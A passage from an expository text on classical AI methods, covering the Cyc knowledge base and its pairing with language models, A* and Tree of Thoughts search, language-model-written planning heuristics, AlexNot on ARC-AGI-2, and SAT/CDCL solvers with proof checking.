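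The staff worked out what to write down by reading ordinary texts and looking for whatever the writer took for granted. Suppose someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". "Its" refers to the horse, but would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A reader must know that horses have heads, and that barns have roofs but no heads, to work this out. The staff would generalise the first fact to animals, then add that an animal normally has one head, keeps it for life and does not share it.

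The staff wrote these assertions in a logical language called CycL. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes have the same king and not the same mother. In logic, the first becomes "there is a king x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y, there is a mother x such that x is y's mother". CycL can also express statements about other statements, such as what one government hopes another believes.

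Nearly every assertion in Cyc is true only by default, so the program collects arguments for and against an answer and ranks them. Suppose most Spaniards speak mainly Spanish at home, most residents of the city of Vitoria speak mainly Basque, and Fred is a Spaniard who lives there. Cyc gives priority to the more specific rule and concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

Some assertions contradict each other because they belong to different settings. Cyc keeps these in separate contexts, called microtheories, each with its own shared assumptions. For example, Jedi exist in the *Star Wars* microtheory but not in the real-world one. Lenat and Feigenbaum had argued that a large knowledge base needs only local consistency, and pointed out that physicists worked for decades with incompatible wave and particle models of light. Microtheories also make assertions shorter, since writers don't have to repeat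 a shared assumption such as "in the year 2023" in each one. Cyc has about 10,000 named microtheories.

CycL's expressiveness makes reasoning very slow, so Cyc stores many assertions a second time in forms that suit particular kinds of questions. One reasoning module works out in advance which things lie inside which others, so it can confirm in a single step that Austin is in the Milky Way. Another solves quadratic equations. By 2023 there were over 1,100 such modules, and each worked on whatever part of a problem it could simplify. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. Lenat's team switched it off in about 2013, after he noticed that more than a million consecutive queries had reached it and timed out. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran faster.

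This history counts against another of Lenat and Feigenbaum's claims, that intelligent behaviour needs no sophisticated new control methods. They could reply that they had always classed such methods as a kind of knowledge, but programmers had to build them one at a time, often after asking a human expert how to avoid a slow chain of reasoning.

### One inference, step by step

Lenat and Marcus give the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. The question is whether the person is smiling. Cyc needs a formal description of the scene, including the fact that the daughter has never walked before, and six default rules:

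- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is doing what.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

The program starts by assuming the opposite of what it wants to show, that the person is not smiling. It then combines statements two at a time. One route runs as follows:

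1. Daughters are children and people love their children, so people love their daughters.
2. The walker is this person's daughter, so the person loves the walker.
3. The person sees the event, so the person knows that the daughter is walking.
4. The daughter has never walked before, so this is a significant accomplishment.
5. The person loves the daughter and knows of the accomplishment, so the person is happy.
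6. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

The last line contradicts the opening assumption, so Cyc rejects the assumption and answers yes. It can print the steps as its explanation.

Each step is logically sound, but the rules have exceptions. If each of the six held in 95% of cases, independently of the others, all six would hold in only about 74% of cases. Long chains of default rules are therefore less secure than long proofs, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge. Somebody also had to think of all six rules first, which shows how much work the approach takes.

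### Forecasts and results

Lenat reported in *CYC* (1995) that the team had spent a person-century on the project. The table compares the original forecast with that report and with the project's status in 2023.

| | Forecast, 1987 | Reported, 1995 | Reported, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | under 1 million concepts | about 100,000 concepts and 1 million handwritten axioms | tens of millions of handwritten assertions |
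| Labour | about 200 person-years | about 100 person-years | about 2,000 person-years |
| Time | about 10 years | 11 years | almost 40 years |
| Cost | $50 million | not stated | about $200 million |
| Source | Lenat and Feigenbaum | Lenat | Lenat and Marcus; cost from Tsai |

The $200 million figure comes from an essay quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025). That is $100,000 per person-year, which is plausible for a team of programmers and logicians. The quoted essay also gives a figure of about 30 million assertions, in line with Lenat and Marcus.

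Lenat kept pushing back the date for the switch to reading. In 1990 he expected it by about 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within another ten years. Around 2001 he told reporters that volunteers on the internet would help Cyc reach 100 million assertions by 2007. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was bringing Cyc to market, and Lenat gave "the doneness of Cyc" as part of the reason. In 2023 people were still checking every axiom by hand before it was added.

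Cyc did find customers. Cycorp, which Lenat formed in the 1990s to continue the work, built a database on terrorism for the US government. At the Cleveland Clinic, doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation) and get a list of candidates for a study, with the reasons for each. Both products were useful, but they resembled the expert systems that Cyc was meant to surpass. People also had to add new medical knowledge for the Cleveland Clinic system.

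### Smith's objection and Lenat's answer

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith reviewed the 1991 version of the threshold argument in a paper published alongside it, *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia*. He complained that Lenat and Feigenbaum went straight from broad intuitions to a detailed building plan and skipped the theory that should connect them. He said they had not explained, for instance, what makes a symbol inside the machine mean anything.

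Smith thought that meaning depends on use and circumstances. Knowing that a meeting starts at noon helps only someone who can tell that it is almost noon and can walk to the room. An encyclopedia states facts, but its reader has to supply that awareness and ability to act. Smith therefore doubted that a store of explicit statements, however large, could amount to intelligence unless the system also took part in the world those statements describe.

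Lenat and Feigenbaum had already answered the complaint about theory in 1987. They thought AI had plenty of theories and too few large experiments, and noted that chemists design drugs with rules of thumb, without solving the equations of quantum mechanics. They also thought a program needed only enough description of perception and movement to reason about people who see and move. Lenat later regarded the idea that intelligence requires a body as mysticism.

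Microtheories partly address Smith's point about circumstances, since they let the truth of a statement vary with time, place and point of view, but someone still has to work out which context applies. Smith, like Dreyfus, has turned out to be about half right. Language models did not get their common sense from handwritten statements, but they handle ordinary conversation after training mostly on text, which weakens the case for participation.

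### Whether the threshold claim failed or never got a test

Lenat and Feigenbaum insisted that AI experiments should be able to prove their designers wrong. Cyc was a poor experiment by that standard because they never specified how much knowledge would be enough. If the program didn't start learning by reading, its developers could always say that it needed more knowledge.

Outsiders could not settle the question either. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, and Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later wrote with Lenat, observed in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Cycorp released part of the system as OpenCyc in 2001 but withdrew it in 2017. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" and says he never managed to use it.

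Enough is public to judge much of the claim anyway. The forecast was off by a factor of ten in labour and about four in time. Lenat and Feigenbaum were also wrong that a program needed a large body of handwritten knowledge before it could learn effectively from text, since language models learn from text without one. In 1987 they had listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of people who wanted an elegant shortcut.

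No one has tested whether a handwritten knowledge base larger than Cyc's would start learning by itself, but the evidence is discouraging. Cyc needed to understand English in order to read, and common sense was supposed to supply that understanding. Yet when Cyc held tens of millions of assertions, Lenat and Marcus still described its command of English as often not good enough. The knowledge principle itself has held up better, since language models also depend on having absorbed a great deal of knowledge about the world.

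### Pairing Cyc with language models

In July 2023, a month before Lenat died, he and Marcus published a proposal to combine Cyc with a language model. The language model would provide fluent English, speed and a far wider range of topics, while Cyc would provide explicit reasoning in which a person could trace every step to its source.

Cyc could, for instance, check a model's statements and flag those that conflict with Cyc's rules. It could also generate millions or billions of obvious truths as training text, including ones people rarely write down, such as that everybody believes cats can breathe. Lenat and Marcus reported that ChatGPT wrongly answered a question about whether Vladimir Putin believes this. They also suggested that Cyc draw new conclusions from a conversation and the model put them into English.

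The model, in turn, would translate English into CycL so that Cyc could add knowledge from written text. Lenat and Marcus proposed training it using Cyc's ability to turn CycL into stilted but readable English. A program could take an assertion from the knowledge base, generate the English version, have the model translate it back, and correct the result against the original. This would produce a very large supply of training examples with known answers, although stilted sentences would prepare the model poorly for ordinary prose.

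Checking a language model's statements with Cyc would be difficult. A rule that holds only by default cannot show that a statement is false, because the statement may describe an exception. Cyc could therefore flag a statement as doubtful but, unlike a verifier for mathematical proofs, could seldom prove it wrong. It would also first have to translate the model's English into its own formal language.

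Lenat and Marcus had a precedent for dividing the work this way. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical methods proposed links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them spurious. Cyc then looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. Some chains implied further facts that researchers could look for in the patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels. Lenat and Marcus do not report how many explanations held up.

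Lenat and Marcus tried a language model on only one sentence. They asked GPT-3, already an old model, to write a CycL question asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day. The answer looked right at first, but it represented the date as doing the touching, got several terms wrong and included nothing to stand for "you". They hoped that Cyc could repair such drafts more easily than it could translate English from scratch, but they did not show Cyc repairing one.

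It is unclear whether anyone has since tested the full proposal. Interest in the original goal has continued since Lenat's death. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), a group of 32 that includes former Cycorp staff, note that researchers still want a comprehensive knowledge resource like the one Cyc was meant to be. Other researchers had already begun to test the central idea of the 2023 proposal, in which a language model translates and a symbolic program does the inference, with general-purpose solvers in place of Cyc.

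## A* and heuristic search, with and without language models

Cyc's developers tried to give programs so much knowledge that they would seldom need to search. Heuristic search needs far less knowledge, just an estimate of how far each situation is from the goal. The best-known heuristic search method is A* (pronounced "A star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael of the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968. They proved that A* always finds the optimal route if its estimates meet one condition.

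### How A* works

A* searches a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges that each have a cost. On a road map, the nodes are junctions and the costs are distances. In the two-jug puzzle, each node is a pair of water levels and each edge is a move with a cost of 1.

For each node n that it reaches, A* calculates

f(n) = g(n) + h(n).

g(n) is the cost of the cheapest route from the start to n found so far, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. Their sum, f(n), estimates the cost of the whole route through n. A* keeps a list of open nodes, which it has reached but not yet explored. At each step it removes the open node with the lowest f and works out the cost of reaching each neighbour through it. If a neighbour is new, or this route to it is cheaper than the one on record, A* records the route and puts the neighbour on the list. It stops when the node it removes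 is the goal.

Suppose two places, A and B, lie between the start S and the goal G. The roads cost 1 for S–A, 4 for S–B, 2 for A–B, 6 for A–G and 2 for B–G. The estimates are h(S) = 4, h(A) = 3, h(B) = 2 and h(G) = 0.

| Step | Node removed | Open list afterwards, with f = g + h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 1 + 3 = 4; B: 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 2 | A | B: 3 + 2 = 5; G: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 3 | B | G: 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 4 | G | finished |

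In step 2, A* finds a route to B through A with a cost of 3, which replaces the old route with a cost of 4. It also reaches G for the first time, at a cost of 7. It keeps searching because B's total of 5 means that a route through B might have a lower cost. It then finds and returns S–A–B–G, which has a cost of 5.

If h(B) rises to 9, B's total is 13 after the first step and 12 after the second. G's total is 7, so A* takes G off the list before B and returns S–A–G without ever exploring B.

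### Why the estimate must not be too high

A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. The true costs to G are 5 from S, 4 from A and 2 from B, so the original estimates were admissible but an estimate of 9 for B was not.

Admissibility is enough to guarantee that A* returns a cheapest route. Let C be the cost of the cheapest route. Until A* has followed that route to the end, at least one node on it is on the open list with its correct g. Call this node n. Since h(n) is at most the true remaining cost, f(n) is at most C. If the goal is also on the list by way of a worse route, its f is the full cost of that route, which is more than C. A* therefore removes n before it can return the worse route. In the example, B was on the list with f = 5 when G was on it with f = 7.

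If the heuristic h never overestimates the remaining cost by more than some amount, the route that A* returns costs at most that much more than the cheapest route. The estimate of 9 was too high by 7, and the resulting route cost 2 more than the cheapest.

A stricter condition, consistency, ensures that A* never has to explore a node twice. A heuristic is consistent if, for every edge from n to m, h(n) is at most the cost of the edge plus h(m), so a step never lowers the estimate by more than the step costs. With a consistent heuristic, A* already has the cheapest route to a node when it removes the node from the list.

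If h(A) is 4 and h(B) is 0 in the example, the heuristic is still admissible because neither value is too high, but the step from A to B costs 2 and lowers the estimate by 4. A* now explores B before A, using the direct road, and reaches G at a cost of 6. It then explores A, finds the cheaper way to B, and must explore B again to find the route that costs 5. A program that did not explore B again would return S–B–G, at a cost of 6.

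An admissible heuristic isn't always useful. If it estimates zero everywhere, A* spreads out from the start in every direction, while perfect estimates would lead it straight to the goal. Programmers often get good admissible estimates by simplifying the problem. On a road map, for instance, they can use the straight-line distance, since no road is shorter.

### What A* needs

A* has to keep every node it reaches in memory. A program that generates a million nodes a second and stores 100 bytes for each fills 64 gigabytes in under eleven minutes. Some variants use much less memory but repeat part of the search.

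A faster method, greedy best-first search, ignores the cost so far and always explores the open node with the lowest h. In the original example, it goes from S to B to G, exploring two nodes instead of three, but its route has a cost of 6. Planning programs often use it when any valid plan will do.

A* and greedy search both need a formal state space, so somebody has to specify what counts as a state, which moves are legal, what each move costs and how to recognise the goal. This is easy for a sliding puzzle and very hard for writing an essay. Both algorithms also need a good heuristic, and Lighthill complained that good heuristics came from human knowledge of each problem. Researchers have tried using language models to supply both the state space and the heuristic.

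### Tree of Thoughts

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model in place of the formal definitions that A* relies on. It draws on Newell, Shaw and Simon's description of problem solving as search through a tree. Each node is a partial solution written in plain text, and each branch adds a "thought", such as an equation or a paragraph of a plan. An ordinary program prompts the model to propose next thoughts, prompts it again to evaluate how promising each resulting partial solution is, and selects which ones to pursue.

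Their main test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. The program asked OpenAI's GPT-4 for possible first equations. For each equation, GPT-4 then rated three times whether the numbers left could make 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program kept the five best candidates and repeated the process for the second and third equations.

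On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4% when it wrote out its steps first, a method called chain of thought. Tree of Thoughts solved 45% when the program kept one candidate at each step and 74% when it kept five. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had failed after the first equation, since the model could not revise it.

Some of the gain came from making more attempts. With 100 chains of thought for each game, at least one was right in 49% of games. Those chains cost $0.47 a game, compared with $0.74 for Tree of Thoughts. Tree of Thoughts still did better, but comparing its 74% success rate with 49% is fairer than comparing it with 4%.

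The Game of 24 doesn't need a language model. There are six ways to choose two of the four numbers and six ways to combine them, which gives 36 first steps. The same reasoning gives 18 second steps and 6 third steps, or 3,888 sequences. An ordinary program can try them all in a fraction of a second and is certain to find a solution if there is one. Tree of Thoughts makes more sense for tasks that nobody can formalise. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-4 write short passages whose paragraphs had to end with given sentences. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs, members of the team preferred the Tree of Thoughts passage 41 times and the chain-of-thought passage 21 times, a modest gain.

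Yao and colleagues compared their method to A*, with the model's self-assessment as the heuristic, but their method lacks the guarantees of A*. The model proposes only some of the possible next steps, so the right one may never enter the tree. Its ratings estimate how likely success is, not the remaining cost, and they can be too pessimistic. In a test on small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct partial solution as impossible because it did not recognise an obsolete word, and the program then abandoned that branch. This is the same kind of error as the estimate of 9 for B. When Yao and colleagues switched the pruning off, the search did worse overall but correctly solved three crosswords it had missed.

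Later systems have not fixed this. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) surveys nine works of this kind and finds none that computes its heuristic from an explicit model of the problem. Two other systems, ToolChain* and Q*, run A* itself over a language model's reasoning steps. ToolChain* estimates the remaining cost from stored plans and the model's estimate of how many steps are left, and Q* uses a trained neural network. Neither method guarantees that it won't overestimate that cost.

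Sharon also points out that these programs cannot reliably detect when two texts describe the same situation. In the Game of 24, calculating 13 − 9 and then 10 − 4 leaves the same numbers as doing the same steps in the other order. A* would merge the two, but a program that compares only the text treats them as different and may explore both.

### What reasoning models did to its advantage

Reasoning models took over much of what the outside program did. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) examines the written reasoning of OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which check their intermediate results and sometimes go back to an earlier point. Developers can also teach this behaviour directly. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes Stream of Search, a method in which researchers run an external search and train a model on the record, so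 that the model learns to search in its own text. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), another survey, concludes that reasoning models depend less on external aids.

*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, solved 14% of Game of 24 problems with chain of thought and 62% with the outside search of Tree of Thoughts. Given only the question, o1 solved 73% and the smaller o1-mini solved 77%. Outside search may help GPT-4o even more when better implemented, since *MDToC* (2025), a paper on a related method, reports a rise from 9% to 88% for the same model.

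The search did not help with every task. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, GPT-4o solved 41.5% of problems by majority vote among five chains of thought, but 12.4% with Tree of Thoughts. The o1 model solved 99.2%. With Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Tree of Thoughts fell behind chain of thought as the problems grew deeper. Parashar and colleagues suggest that errors in the model's choice of steps accumulate as the search goes deeper. Searching also uses many more tokens. On the Game of 24, the smallest Llama model generated about 4,500 times as many tokens with Tree of Thoughts as with chain of thought, and its score fell from 6% to 1%.

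Training a model to write out the tree itself, as *TSLM* (2026) proposes, avoids the many separate calls to the model and the outside program that coordinates them. But models can search inefficiently in text. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) describes models trained on records of depth-first search, which follows one line until it fails and then goes back. These models learned an inefficient way of searching and wrote far more than necessary. A version trained on shortened records did about as well as a model trained to write only solutions. Rahman and Mishra (2025), in *A Fragile Number Sense*, gave reasoning models 25 games of 24 at a time and told them not to write code. Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all struggled to search efficiently. These models are now more than a year old, and 25 games in one prompt is a harder test than one at a time. Still, a program that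 tried all 3,888 sequences would have solved every game, and a model allowed to write code could have written that program.

Parashar and colleagues did not run Tree of Thoughts on top of o1, so they did not test whether an external search could improve a reasoning model further. Their results do show that the search can happen inside the model, though a reasoning model gives no more guarantee than Tree of Thoughts did.

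### Heuristics written by a language model

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have a language model write the heuristic as a computer program, which a classical search then uses without calling the model again. The problems are already in a formal language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). One PDDL file describes a domain, such as moving parcels by truck, with its possible facts and actions. Another describes a single task, with its objects, starting situation and goal.

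Planning programs normally rely on heuristics that work for any domain. A common one, h<sup>FF</sup>, estimates the distance to the goal by planning in a simplified world where actions never make a fact false, so a truck that drives from London to Paris is then in both cities. Heuristics made for one domain can be better, but somebody has to write them or train a system to learn them.

For each domain, Corrêa and colleagues sent the model the domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. They asked for a Python function that estimates the number of actions left. They sent the same request 25 times, ran greedy best-first search with each function on the 99 training tasks, and kept the function that solved the most. They then tested it on 90 new tasks, with 30 minutes for each. The new tasks were much larger,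 with up to 488 blocks in Blocksworld, compared with at most 29 in training.

Corrêa and colleagues tested the models' heuristics on 720 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They ran these heuristics in Pyperplan, a planner written in Python for teaching. For comparison, they ran standard heuristics in Pyperplan and in Fast Downward, a much faster C++ planner that many leading planners build on.

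| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved, of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| h<sup>FF</sup> | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Written by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 214 |
| Written by DeepSeek-V3 | Pyperplan | 283 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pyperplan | 296 |
| Written by Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Pyperplan | 305 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |
| h<sup>FF</sup> | Fast Downward | 295 |
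| Best general-purpose heuristic tested (h<sup>add</sup>) | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned separately for each domain | Fast Downward | 371 |

In Pyperplan, DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 373 tasks and h<sup>FF</sup> solved 243. Only the heuristic differed, so the gain of 130 tasks is due to the model. Blocksworld and Spanner, a domain about collecting tools in a corridor, account for 82 of the 130, and both have simple strategies that a person could program. In Floortile, DeepSeek-R1's heuristic solved 4 tasks and h<sup>FF</sup> solved 10. Still, DeepSeek-R1's total matched that of the best system for learning heuristics, which used the faster planner.

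The method was also cheap. DeepSeek-R1's 25 attempts cost about $0.77 per domain, and the chosen heuristic can be reused for any number of tasks in that domain. Tree of Thoughts cost nearly as much for a single Game of 24 puzzle. About 8.5% of DeepSeek-R1's functions crashed on every training task, but this did little harm because the selection step discarded them.

The planner is sound, meaning it never returns an invalid plan, even if the model's heuristic code is wrong. The search builds plans only from legal actions, and the heuristic affects only the order in which it tries them.

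Completeness is less secure, because a function that crashes, never finishes or rates a solvable situation as infinitely far from the goal can prevent the search from finding a plan. A poor estimate usually just delays the search. The checklist included a warning against infinite values, but the selection step tested the functions only on training tasks.

The method doesn't guarantee shortest plans either. Greedy search doesn't guarantee them even with an admissible heuristic, and Corrêa and colleagues told the models that admissibility was unnecessary. DeepSeek-R1's Blocksworld heuristic adds 1 for each misplaced block and 2 for each block above it, so a block that sits on several misplaced blocks counts several times. For a tower of ten misplaced blocks the estimate is 100, although 40 actions are always enough to lift each block onto the table and then put it in its place. Because the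 heuristic can overestimate, A* would lose its guarantee of shortest plans with it too. It works well for greedy search because it tends to be lower in better states, and in Blocksworld it led to consistently shorter plans than h<sup>FF</sup> did.

The full guarantee of A* requires a proof that the model's function never overestimates. The proof must cover all possible tasks, so no number of test runs can replace it. When any valid plan will do, the method now competes with models that work without a planner. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that the strongest of these models solve about as many tasks as the best classical planners but use far more computing power.

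### AlexNot: program search without a neural network

A program can also search for the rule that explains a set of examples. AlexNot, by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), does this without a neural network. Case and Danger tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that each give two to six pairs of "before" and "after" coloured grids. The solver has to work out the hidden rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and there are too few examples to train a neural network in the ordinary way. People typically spend a couple of minutes on each puzzle, and most people can solve most of them.

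AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It prefers programs that describe the examples compactly, meaning simple programs that make few errors. It uses evolutionary search, repeatedly varying its candidates and keeping the better ones. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on ideas such as movement and counting act as a heuristic by guiding what it tries. Unlike A*, the search cannot guarantee that it has found the best program.

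AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time and $0.000035 for each. Case and Danger consider this on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 ARC contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison is a little generous to AlexNot, because the contest scores come from private puzzles, while anyone can study the public ones. Contest entries also run on limited hardware, and the largest commercial models score much higher but cost much more.

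Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either system alone. If AlexNot did about as well on those puzzles as on the public ones, more than half of the combined score came from NVARC. AlexNot needed less than five minutes on the contest's hardware for all 240 puzzles. Anthropic's Claude language models helped Case and Danger with the code and research for AlexNot.

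## SAT solvers, and language models that improve them

SAT solvers use the same input format and general-purpose heuristics for every problem, whereas A* needs a new state space, and usually a new heuristic, for each kind of problem. Engineers and mathematicians translate a timetable, a chip design or a conjecture into a very simple logical language, and the same program searches for an answer.

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Solvers take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. A clause joins variables or negated variables with "or", so (¬a ∨ b) means "a is false or b is true". For example, the clauses (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ b) and (¬b) are unsatisfiable because the third requires b to be false, and then a would have to be true for the first clause and false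 for the second.

A SAT formula for exam timetabling has one variable for each pairing of an exam with a time slot. Some clauses require each exam to have a slot, and others forbid two exams from sharing a slot if a student takes both. An assignment that satisfies the formula gives a timetable, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, no timetable exists.

### What NP-completeness implies

A formula with 300 variables has 2<sup>300</sup> possible assignments, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, yet a program can quickly check any one of them. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

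Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete, so a program can efficiently translate any problem in NP into a SAT formula (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*). A method that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

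The theorem is about the worst case, and formulas from engineering are usually much easier than that. Solvers now handle some that have millions of variables and clauses. But they aren't guaranteed to finish quickly, and a solver may run for weeks on a formula from the next chip design without finding an answer.

### Backtracking with unit propagation

Modern solvers grew out of a procedure that Martin Davis, George Logemann and Donald Loveland published in 1962. It is called DPLL, with the P for Hilary Putnam, who had devised an earlier method with Davis. The program picks a variable and guesses its value, which is called a decision. It then applies unit propagation, which means that if every item in a clause but one is false, the remaining item must be true. Each value found this way may force others.

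Suppose a formula includes these four clauses:

(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d), (¬b ∨ ¬d)

It also has a variable e, which appears only in other clauses. The program first decides that e is true, which has no effect on these four, and then that a is true. Propagation runs as follows:

1. Since a is true, (¬a ∨ b) forces b to be true.
2. In the same way, (¬a ∨ c) forces c to be true.
3. Since b and c are true, (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d) forces d to be true.
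4. Now b and d are both true, so (¬b ∨ ¬d) is false.

A false clause is called a conflict. When DPLL reaches one, it goes back to its latest decision and tries the opposite value, so here it sets *a* to false. If both values of a variable fail, it goes back to the previous decision. If both values of the first variable fail, the formula is unsatisfiable.

DPLL keeps no record of why setting a to true failed. If a conflict elsewhere later makes it switch e to false, it may try a as true again and repeat the same four steps. With 20 irrelevant variables decided before a, it could reach the conflict from setting a to true about a million times.

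### Conflict-driven clause learning

GRASP, a solver from the 1990s, fixed this by analysing each conflict and adding a new clause that rules out its cause. This method, called conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), uses resolution, a rule that combines two clauses that disagree about exactly one variable. For example, it derives (¬b ∨ ¬c) from (¬b ∨ ¬d) and (¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d). If d is true, the first clause requires ¬b, and if d is false, the second requires ¬b or ¬c, so (¬b ∨ ¬c) holds either way.

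The solver starts with the clause that failed and works backwards through the propagation, each time combining its current clause with the one that forced a value.

| Current clause | Variable | Clause that forced its value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬b ∨ ¬d | d | ¬b ∨ ¬c ∨ d | ¬b ∨ ¬c |
| ¬b ∨ ¬c | c | ¬a ∨ c | ¬a ∨ ¬b |
| ¬a ∨ ¬b | b | ¬a ∨ b | ¬a |

It stops when the clause contains only one variable set since the latest decision. Here the learned clause is ¬a, which follows from the formula whatever the value of e. The solver therefore jumps back to the beginning, withdrawing both decisions, and sets a to false for good. Setting b to false then satisfies the remaining two clauses. If the learned clause had been (¬a ∨ ¬f), with f decided much earlier, the solver would have gone back to the point just after deciding f.

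Chaff, a solver from 2001, made the method fast. Solvers spend most of their time on propagation, and Chaff used a data structure that let it skip most clauses until they might force a variable's value. It also favored variables involved in recent conflicts when choosing which to assign next. Modern solvers restart their search often, keeping the clauses they have learned, and from time to time delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help.

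CDCL was up to a hundred times faster than any other approach at solving formulas from hardware verification. Four of the 19 solvers in the 2002 SAT Competition used it, but almost all leading solvers use it today.

Computers also became much faster over the same period. To separate the two effects, Fichte and two colleagues compared 20-year-old solvers on new computers with modern solvers on 20-year-old computers. The new machines sped up the old solvers, but the researchers concluded that better algorithms account for more of the progress.

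### Chips, mathematics and proofs

Chip designers use SAT solvers for bounded model checking, which tests whether a system can reach a faulty state within a given number of steps. The formula encodes the system's state at each step, the allowed changes between steps, and the requirement that one of the states is faulty. A satisfying assignment gives the sequence of states that leads to the fault. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the system can't reach a faulty state within that many steps, though it may reach one later. Designers also use SAT solvers to check that an optimised circuit still behaves like the original, by searching for an input that makes the two circuits' outputs differ.

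In mathematics, a SAT solver settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem. The question is whether you can colour every positive whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with x² + y² = z², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. Each number becomes a variable, and each triple becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. Such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer is no. The proof takes up about 200 terabytes, too much for a person to read.

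Such a result is useful only if it can be checked. Anyone can check a satisfying assignment by putting the values into the formula. But in the early SAT competitions, a wrong answer of "unsatisfiable" was detected only if another solver found a satisfying assignment.

Solvers now write out a proof, which is mostly the list of clauses they learned. To check ¬a in the example, a separate program assumes that a is true, applies unit propagation, and reaches the conflict. It then accepts ¬a and moves to the next clause. If the list ends with an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy, the formula is unsatisfiable. The common proof format, DRAT, also allows some steps that do not follow from the formula but cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. The final checkers are small programs that have been formally proved correct.

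Solvers in the SAT Competition's main track must supply these proofs. The competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualify any solver that gives a wrong answer or an incorrect proof. Users therefore don't have to trust the code of a solver that logs proofs, and this became important when language models began to write that code.

### SMT

Plain SAT has no numbers, so a condition such as days ≤ 30 is awkward to express. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) adds arithmetic and other structures. The best-known SMT solver is Z3.

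An SMT solver usually has a SAT solver at its core, which treats each condition as a true-or-false variable. If the SAT solver makes both "days ≤ 30" and "days ≥ 45" true, a second program that handles arithmetic detects that they cannot both hold, and the SAT solver learns a clause that forbids the combination. The two programs repeat this until they find values that work or show that there are none. Systems in which a language model translates a word problem for a solver often use SMT.

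### Why SAT succeeded, and the small formulas that still defeat solvers

SAT solvers are a partial counterexample to Lighthill's argument that combinatorial explosion would make a general method fail on real problems. They come close to what Newell and Simon wanted from GPS, a single method for any problem stated in the right form, and they automatically determine which variables to try first.

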